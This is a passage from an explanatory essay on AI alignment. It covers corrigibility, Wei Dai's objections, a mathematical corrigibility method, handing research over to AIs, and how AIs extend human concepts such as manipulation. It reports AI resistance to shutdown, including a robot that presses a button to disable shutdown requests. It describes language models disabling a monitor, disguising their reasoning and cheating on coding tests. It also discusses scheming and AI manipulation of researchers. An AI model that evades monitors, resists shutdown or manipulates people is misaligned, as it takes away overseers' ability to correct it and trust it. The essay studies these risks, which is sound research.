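The same commenter pointed out that the comparison with religion also raises a problem. A believer who took every doubt to a pastor and let the pastor talk them out of it would never escape a false religion. Likewise, correction brings a system into closer agreement with its overseer, which is an improvement only if the overseer is right.

Wei Dai made this into a general objection in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). An overseer and a corrigible AI can be viewed together as one agent, whose values may be a distorted version of the overseer's true values. The objection assumes that people can be wrong about their own values. The overseer might give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, prefer advisers who agree with her, or try a new AI-enabled experience without realising that it would change her for the worse.

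In the toy model, e measures the distance from what the overseer wants now. If her current wishes are 0.5 away from her true values, an AI that gets within 0.04 of those wishes is still at least 0.46 away from her true values. So Dai argues that anyone who considers corrigible AI safe must also assume a basin of attraction around the overseer's *true* values, in which she and the AI gradually correct her mistakes. But if there is such a basin, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could start with some errors and benefit from it too, so corrigibility would lose much of its claimed advantage.

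One answer is that Christiano's programme never set out to specify human values. Zhu leaves the question of what people should do with their AI assistants to politics and philosophy, and argues that a world run by foolish people would be bad, but better than one in which AI had killed everyone. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the induction preserves obedience to an overseer and can't by itself preserve anything better.

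Another reader objected that every successor in the chain can check against the same overseer, so errors need not build up as they could if each system copied the one before it. The chain would go wrong only if every successor made the same mistake about her, or if the AIs changed her preferences along the way. This is a good reason to expect k to be below 1 for mistakes *about* the overseer. It gives less reason to expect this for the overseer's own mistakes, unless the AI can tell what she deeply values from what she currently says.

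A more hopeful commenter suggested that the basin might be broad in some directions and narrow in others. People with good general methods of thinking can notice their mistakes about particular values, so a system that learned those methods might correct itself too. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that at most three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophical questions about AI.

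Others thought corrigibility would at least stop people from permanently locking in the wrong values. Dai replied that an overseer who dislikes criticism could also lock them in through a corrigible AI. An AI that had explicitly learned the overseer's values might even make the problem easier to spot, because others could examine what it had learned.

One commenter asked whether a series of steps, each acceptable to the people alive at the time, could lead to a terrible outcome. The example was a future in which everyone has an electrode in the pleasure centre of their brain. Those people would be content and would not ask a corrigible AI to change anything.

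### A goal that accepts correction

Most of this debate assumes that someone can build a corrigible system. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a mathematical recipe for one. Under its definition, which is narrower than Christiano's, a goal is corrigible if it gives an agent no reason to avoid changes to that goal that people request through a designated channel. Shutting the agent down counts as such a change.

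Almost any ordinary goal fails this test, because an agent is less likely to achieve its goal if someone replaces it. Suppose a robot has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off this route disables the requests. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse requests, it will make a detour to press the button. If they instead reward it for being shut down, it will try to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

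Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any request at no cost, so that pressing the button becomes a waste of time. It then scores each action by how well the original goal would do *if* the agent refused, whether or not it really does, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

score = value of the action if the agent refuses + δ (if it accepts)

With some made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the robot's choices look like this:

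| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepts shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button, refuses shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button, accepts shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot takes the direct route under both goals, but it accepts shutdown only under the transformed goal. The agent considers only the score of its present action, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later. MONA is similarly short-sighted, but it uses a human's forecast, while Hudson's method uses the agent's own.

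Hudson proves that this recipe makes a goal corrigible if the goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on which goals the agent has. Until somebody first requests an update, the agent also achieves its original goal as well as it would have if that goal had not been transformed. The proof applies when an agent's actions have the same results whatever its goals are, and under that condition no other corrigible goal can do better. The transformed goal also gives the agent no reason to stop people from interrupting it in the middle of an action.

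The theorem most relevant to the induction is about successors. A corrigible agent would be of little use if it built a more capable replacement that refused correction. Hudson extends the method by letting the agent refuse updates to its successors too, and by penalising it for creating any agent that isn't corrigible or wouldn't pass the property on. The penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by doing so. Under the theorem, every later generation is then corrigible, but only if designers already know which actions to penalise. Hudson suggests that in the short term they could approximate these as the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. To recognise them in general, designers would have to solve much of the problem of judging a successor.

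The proofs describe agents that choose the best action for their goal, and a trained network may not fit that description. The method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so doesn't set back its goal, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the channel always sets back its goal. An agent could also block an update by accident, or do great damage before anyone requests one.

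Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their instructions, without any training. The models had to pass coding tests that were impossible without cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed a plan to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent.

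The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time. The method should produce this result, since their original goal was to pass the tests and nobody had corrected it. In the toy model, the system's resistance to correction is one reason for k to be high, and Hudson's method removes it. Someone still has to notice the error and know how to fix it, and Christiano hoped that a corrigible AI would actively help with both.

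### Letting AIs judge their successors

The argument began with a human overseer and an AI judging each successor together. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers what would have to be true before people could leave nearly all of this work to AIs. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks human oversight will become too slow to compete as AIs improve. It would much prefer more time, and warns that a rushed handover would be extremely risky.

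Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs must be corrigible and also wise and competent enough to make each generation better at handling the situation than the last. Corrigibility isn't enough because a perfectly obedient AI could still cause a disaster by misjudging how quickly to build more powerful systems. Redwood is fairly confident that some such basin exists, but says it may be very hard to get into.

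Its conditions for handing over are roughly these:

- The AIs accept correction and shutdown through an official process that people ultimately control, and don't seek power for themselves.
- They try to do good work even when nobody can check it, as with decisions about overall strategy.
- They match top human experts at safety research, at anticipating problems and at making decisions with little feedback.
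- They keep these qualities through the equivalent of years or decades of work, during which they will learn more about themselves and their position.

Redwood would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the job. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and probably less likely to scheme, meaning to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims. They would still work much faster than people, and could decide whether a more capable successor was safe. This follows the logic of the induction, except that people would approve only the first AIs, which would then approve the next ones. A mistake in the human approval might therefore be the last one that people had a chance to correct.

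Redwood thinks AIs with a reasonable expert's judgement would be good enough to trust, even though safety experts disagree sharply with one another, because the AIs could do enough work to pursue several strategies at once and test many of the disputed questions. Poor judgement within the range of reasonable experts might make progress several times slower without making it fail.

The AIs also need enough of a lead over other developers to do safety work as well as increase their abilities. Redwood calls the extra effort a tax. If improving a system takes 100 days of research and keeping the improved version trustworthy takes another 50, the tax is 50 per cent. The tax might be tiny, or it might be ten times the effort of the improvement. AIs without that lead would have to choose between falling behind and building successors they didn't fully trust.

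To check the conditions, Redwood relies mainly on tests of how the AIs behave. These tests would have to be smaller than the real task, which might involve hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, and some decisions would be too dangerous to test even once. Redwood tentatively guesses that if the first AIs are good enough, they have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. This estimate takes the first premise of the induction as given. Redwood mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming, though it considers doing so a large part of the difficulty.

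## Judgement in cases no one has met before

Redwood would hand over to AIs with the judgement of a reasonable expert, but those AIs would soon face decisions that no expert has ever made. Good judgement in familiar cases doesn't guarantee good judgement in new ones. An AI might apply a human concept to a new case in a way that people would reject. People may also have no settled way of applying the concept to that case, so the AI couldn't learn one from them.

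### Going on in the same way

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a very general form of the problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

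Every sum she has ever done fits this function as well as it fits addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125. As *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) explains, the sceptic is asking what fact about her makes "plus" refer to addition.

The two systems that learned to pay invoices posed a milder problem than the one Kripke's sceptic raises. Their training records didn't show which rule the office manager followed, but he could have told the designers what he would do with a large invoice from a known supplier. The sceptic claims that nothing in the woman's past, including her thoughts, settled what she meant. If she says she was following a rule for counting, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* cites Paul Boghossian's observation that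 the argument, if it works at all, applies to thoughts as well as words.

One reply is that she meant addition because she was disposed to add. Sanson objects in *Meaning and Rule-Following* that her dispositions cover only a finite number of cases, while addition covers infinitely many. Another objection is that what she would say can differ from what she should say. If she tends to forget to carry when tired, we say she made a mistake, not that she meant a different function. This is awkward for theories that define a good verdict as what someone would say in suitable conditions. People have learned which conditions lead to mistakes in familiar subjects, but they may not know this in a new one.

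The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* says that, on Kripke's reading, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. This test works well for arithmetic, where nearly everyone applies the rules in the same way and teachers correct children who don't. It helps much less with a question nobody has considered, because there is no common practice to agree with.

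Goals given to machines are open to reinterpretation too. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) warns that an advanced machine may interpret a rule in ways that are valid but that people don't approve of. The machine is useful because it can find new ways of doing things, but this ability also makes such interpretations more likely.

Sometimes the concept itself breaks down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. When they gave it up, they had to find a new framework and carry the old results over, rather than throw out all the physics built on the ether. Armstrong thinks an AI whose goals rely on a broken concept needs to do something similar, which he calls concept extrapolation.

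### Human-like philosophy

Philosophers often extend concepts to strange cases. They might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then imagine a woman who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers then look for a reflective equilibrium between the theory and the intuition. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares this process to how a trained model handles distribution shift. People's familiar uses of a concept are like training data, and philosophy is one way to extend the concept beyond those uses.

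Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Two people who agree that cruelty is wrong and that curing disease is good can still disagree about whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend their shared practices to such a case, yet they may care a great deal that an AI does it in *their* way. They may understand their own way poorly, and it may be complicated and depend on accidents of human psychology. Teaching it to an AI would then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

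In this use of "human-like", the method matters because it is ours, so no one has to show that human judgement matches an independent standard. But people may not share a method. Carlsmith accepts this and treats it like the question of whom an AI should be aligned with, which the essay leaves open. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai finds the problem harder to set aside, arguing that people disagree so much, even within one philosophical tradition, that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Designers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the whole range of human traditions or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these attractive.

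Human concepts may also be too limited for some new cases. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants and do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. They help the ants with bridge-building and defence, but never investigate the world scientifically because ants have no concept of science. An AI that kept strictly to human concepts might miss something equally important. Carlsmith's method leaves some room for this because philosophy can revise a practice as well as extend it, as when someone who thought it was fine to eat meat later decides it is wrong.

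### Knowing how and being disposed to

Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI must be good at human-like philosophy, and it must actually do philosophy that way when it meets a new case. The capability doesn't guarantee the disposition, just as a con artist may know exactly what an honest person would say and still lie.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, because a superintelligent AI would know how people would extend their concepts. But it might arrive too late if people want to rely on weaker systems for safety research first.

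Disposition is the main challenge. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats it mostly as a case of getting good work from an AI when the work is hard to check, but gives two reasons why philosophy might be harder than other such work:

- Alien species would probably converge on similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because some ways lead to better predictions. If human ethics is more arbitrary, an AI is less likely to pick up the human way of doing it while learning other things.
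- Forecasters can practise on events that will happen next month, but ethics never gives this kind of feedback. People can observe that a moral consensus has formed without learning whether it is right.

The essay's remedies are mostly familiar from other alignment work. Developers could collect examples of people extending a concept in real situations, which may be more useful than academic papers. They could also have the best available human judges assess reasoning they could not have produced themselves, and add AI help as models improve. In contained settings, developers could let AIs reflect on their values, or even modify themselves, and observe the results.

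Dai doubts that tools like these are enough, because human feedback is slow and expensive and has no trustworthy ground truth. Dai also thinks human evaluation is unsafe against a system optimising at a superhuman level. Wen and colleagues' study lends this some support. The programmers in it approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, even though they could run tests, which people judging a moral argument can't do.

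Evaluators might also reject good arguments because the conclusions sound odd. A podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought discusses the risk of locking in something mediocre by selecting against "weird" moral conclusions. In a society that took slavery for granted, evaluators might well have marked down an AI that argued for abolition.

### Influence that nobody can assess

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AIs will have to extend. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative and telling someone the time clearly isn't, but people have no good account of cases in between, such as emotional rhetoric. They have managed without one partly because their power over each other is limited. An advanced AI could predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers.

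Suppose an AI is advising Hugh, the nurse who is thinking of working abroad, and has six true and relevant facts to tell him. It can present them in 720 orders. Suppose also that about seven of these would lead Hugh to accept the job. A human adviser who happened to use one of the seven would have done nothing wrong. But an AI that could predict his response to each order would be choosing his decision whenever it chose an order. It could pick at random, but it might know that a random order would probably leave Hugh with a false impression. The ordinary concept of manipulation gives little guidance here because it developed among people who couldn't make such predictions.

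The AI could ask people what they consider manipulative, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may not work. The situation may be too complicated for anyone to understand, such as when a person interacts with a million bots through some elaborate data structure. There may not be enough time to ask. Or people might approve if the AI explained the situation in one way and object if it explained it in another.

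Philosophers may not be able to give the AI a precise definition of manipulation either. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces the everyday notion of manipulation to people's intuitions about free will. If those intuitions rest on a mistaken picture of the mind, the concept of manipulation is flawed in the same way as physics that assumed an ether. An AI that understood the mind better would have to work out what, if anything, should replace the concept.

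Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs would be an existential catastrophe, so an AI must extend the human concept of manipulation correctly without human help. The AI's starting concept must also be close to the human one, because in borderline cases a small difference in the concept or in how the AI extends it can change the verdict. This requirement is an important exception to Carlsmith's argument in an earlier essay that somewhat alien motivations could be safe.

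### Dangers that need no subtle philosophy

Carlsmith doesn't think most of alignment is like this. Killing everyone, escaping from the developers' computers and lying about one's motives are among the worst things an AI could do, and it doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise them as wrong. Many subtler questions matter less, and an AI that hasn't gone rogue could often just ask people what to do.

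Difficult cases may also matter less *because* they are difficult. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, or the pattern may count as alive but lack most of what makes life valuable. This won't hold for every borderline case. People disagree about whether a fetus is a person, but few of them think the disagreement makes the question less important.

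Carlsmith adds that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and life goes on. Such a mistake is existential only if it leads humanity permanently down the wrong path.

Critics may reply that an AI optimising hard enough will find a borderline case of any concept. Yudkowsky has argued that people could not even build an AI to maximise paperclips, because it would make things that it counted as paperclips but they didn't. Carlsmith answers that a concept has to withstand only the pressure that a particular AI puts on it. That pressure is lower if the AI uses honesty only to filter its options.

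### Whether people are safe

Dai compares people to trained models. Image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures and on pictures designed to fool them. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to be more robust. If they aren't, the induction in which people and AIs together approve each successor starts from an overseer who may not be safe.

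Even a well-meaning AI could lead people's values astray. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent pleasures that they couldn't resist. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for inputs that make their judgement fail. If people asked it for a moral argument, it might produce one that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

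Other AIs could do this deliberately, and Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage. An AI learning to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, while a defending AI has the much harder task of telling manipulation from useful information. Someone who is certain of their values can tell their AI to block every message that might change those values, but someone who still hopes to learn would lose that chance by doing so.

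One reader asked how human values could be wrong, when they are the standard an AI is supposed to meet. Dai answered that people's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and behave more or less randomly outside it. It would be a mistake to treat a random response as what someone really values. A response-based theory of value can accept this, but then needs a way to tell which responses are random, and Kripke's sceptic would doubt that anything in a person's past could determine which ones are.

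Another reader thought the parallel with classifiers was weaker than it looks. Classifiers can fail on images very close to their training data, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those people evolved in. People can also notice that a situation is strange and stop to think. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that one can override the other. Cults and Nazism show that people can exploit these weaknesses in one another even without superhuman powers of persuasion.

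Dai once suggested giving an AI the ultimate goal of serving what people would conclude in a safe and supportive environment. The AI would learn from real people as a means to this goal, and could stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. A critic said he would often trust people in a situation more than idealised people judging it from afar. The design also depends on the AI being right about whose values are corrupted. If it mistakes sound judgement for corruption, it will ignore the people who have it.

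### Reasoning that nobody can specify

If people's values give no reliable answer in a new situation, they can still try to work one out. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as the ability to do this. People sometimes notice that a question is outside their experience, feel confused and reason about it, whereas a trained model would just extrapolate. Philosophy may be a fully general method, but it is very slow. Dai compares it to a computer that can keep revising its output forever. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether it has.

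An obvious way to speed philosophy up is to train a model on it. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts to show what the model might miss:

| What philosophers do | Why a model may fail to learn it |
|---|---|
| Propose new ideas and arguments | There are few examples to learn from |
| Evaluate existing arguments | This may not be too difficult |
| Change how they propose and evaluate, in response to past arguments | The change happens inside people, where nobody can observe it |

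Developers might be tempted to train only the part that evaluates arguments, then have a computer search for the arguments that score best. This is the actor-and-grader design that Turner rejected. It might go well, but Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that without a deeper understanding of philosophy.

One commenter suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning. If the models kept agreeing with each other and with people reasoning in protected conditions, developers could start to trust them. Dai thought this much riskier than understanding philosophy properly, because every model might fail on classes of problems that nobody would know to test for.

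*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful, arguing that AIs could mimic whatever enables people to know philosophical truths. This seems possible in principle. But Dai's table is about what developers can learn from the available evidence, and they may not learn enough from it to build such an imitation.

### Training away doubt

Dai has since argued that alignment training could make an AI worse at philosophy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

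1. Nobody has solved the problem of what values are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it.
2. On some of the plausible views, an AI should not always serve human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, for example, it should follow them when people are wrong.
3. So a competent AI can't be certain that it is right to be aligned with people.
4. Training an AI to be aligned discourages this doubt.
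5. So the training may suppress or distort the AI's philosophical reasoning.

The AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, since this view fits best with unquestioning service. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, because a corrigible AI must accept correction from people who may understand the issue less well than it does.

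The fourth step seems the weakest. Judges can doubt that a law is just and still apply it faithfully, and an AI could likewise follow instructions while unsure that they are right. Training would have to reward the obedience without punishing the doubt, which may be difficult. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning led it to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. A model under pressure to sound committed might similarly stop expressing its doubts without resolving them.

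A commenter proposed separating the jobs. One system would do philosophical research without applying its conclusions to itself, another would use that research to plan on people's behalf, and simple tools would carry out instructions. This would remove much of the conflict if the systems stayed separate, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the research system. Dai was unsure how much weight to give the argument, but said it reduced the hope of building AIs that are both aligned and philosophically competent.

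### Gut reactions as a safeguard

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among humanity's safety mechanisms. One reader argued instead that reflection leads people in unpredictable directions and that their instincts keep them safe. Someone whose grand theory of society implies they must kill a class of people to bring about a golden age should listen to the gut feeling that killing so many is wrong. Dale and Saad's work on debunking arguments suggests a similar worry about AIs, since an AI that changes its values in response to one revisionary argument is probably vulnerable to others.

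Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Few people have a gut feeling they would trust on these questions. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe answer either, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

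Instinct is most useful against familiar wrongs such as mass killing, which are much the same dangers that Carlsmith says need no subtle philosophy. It offers less protection against manipulation, because a skilful manipulator can make the victim feel that nothing is wrong. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. But when they disagree about a new case, it isn't clear what to do, and waiting may also do harm.

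### Where Carlsmith and Dai part

Carlsmith and Dai agree that AIs will have to extend human concepts to new cases, and that doing it badly could be disastrous. They disagree about how much people must understand beforehand. Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the full path, as they always have. They don't need to "meta-solve" philosophy, meaning to be confident in advance about how to reach the right answers. Dai thinks a good long-term future seems to require at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it. In Dai's view, people would need an account of the right way to reflect on values, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

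That is a very high standard, and there may be no such account to find. One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspected that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Another replied that this would make the problem more urgent, because AIs can be left to discover a correct method, but if there isn't one, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand over to smarter systems. This reply also applies to Carlsmith's view that the method may be ours without being objectively correct.

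Carlsmith and Dai also disagree about whether people could undo their mistakes. Carlsmith would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to make later systems more human-like where it matters. This assumes that people could still change course if the first AIs turned out to be poor philosophers. Dai fears that AIs could overtake people in most fields while lagging behind in philosophy, and that it would then be too late to stop. Dai sees one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the AIs to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to pause. Dai thinks AIs will probably lack this insight by default too, but that it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy itself.

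Carlsmith comes close to Dai's position on manipulation. The AIs that help with alignment research will already be able to manipulate the researchers, so people can't leave this problem for those AIs to solve. Manipulated researchers might never see a reason to change course.
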